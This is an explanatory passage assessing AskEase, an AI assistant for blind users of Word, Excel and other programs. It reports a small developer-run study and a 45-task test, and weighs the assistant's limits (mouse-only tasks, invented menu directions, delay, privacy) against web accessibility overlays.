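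Twelve blind people tried two unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel with AskEase and two similar ones with their usual tools, mostly search engines and chatbots. In 20 minutes they completed an average of 1.5 of the two tasks with AskEase and 0.5 without it. They also reported less effort and frustration with AskEase. This is better evidence of benefit than any study of overlays has produced, because it measured whether people finished their tasks. But the test was small, AskEase's own developers ran it, and none of the tasks was on a website. One participant, a programmer, did better with a coding tool he already knew.

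The developers also tried 45 tasks in 12 programs, including a web browser, with the screen turned off. They completed 43, but only 18 after AskEase's first answer. One of the two failures was drawing a circle, which required dragging with a mouse. AskEase would probably also fail on a hospital calendar that works only with a mouse. For a Chrome setting, it gave directions through menus that didn't exist. A person can try again after that mistake, but a wrong instruction on a benefit form could do more damage.

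An assistant of this kind could still help where an overlay can't reach, such as in an outside booking system or a PDF. The user decides when to ask for help, and the same assistant works in every program. But the user has to wait about ten seconds for each answer, and anything private on the screen goes to the company that runs the model. A public body also can't count the assistant as a repair, because the page remains just as faulty for visitors without it.
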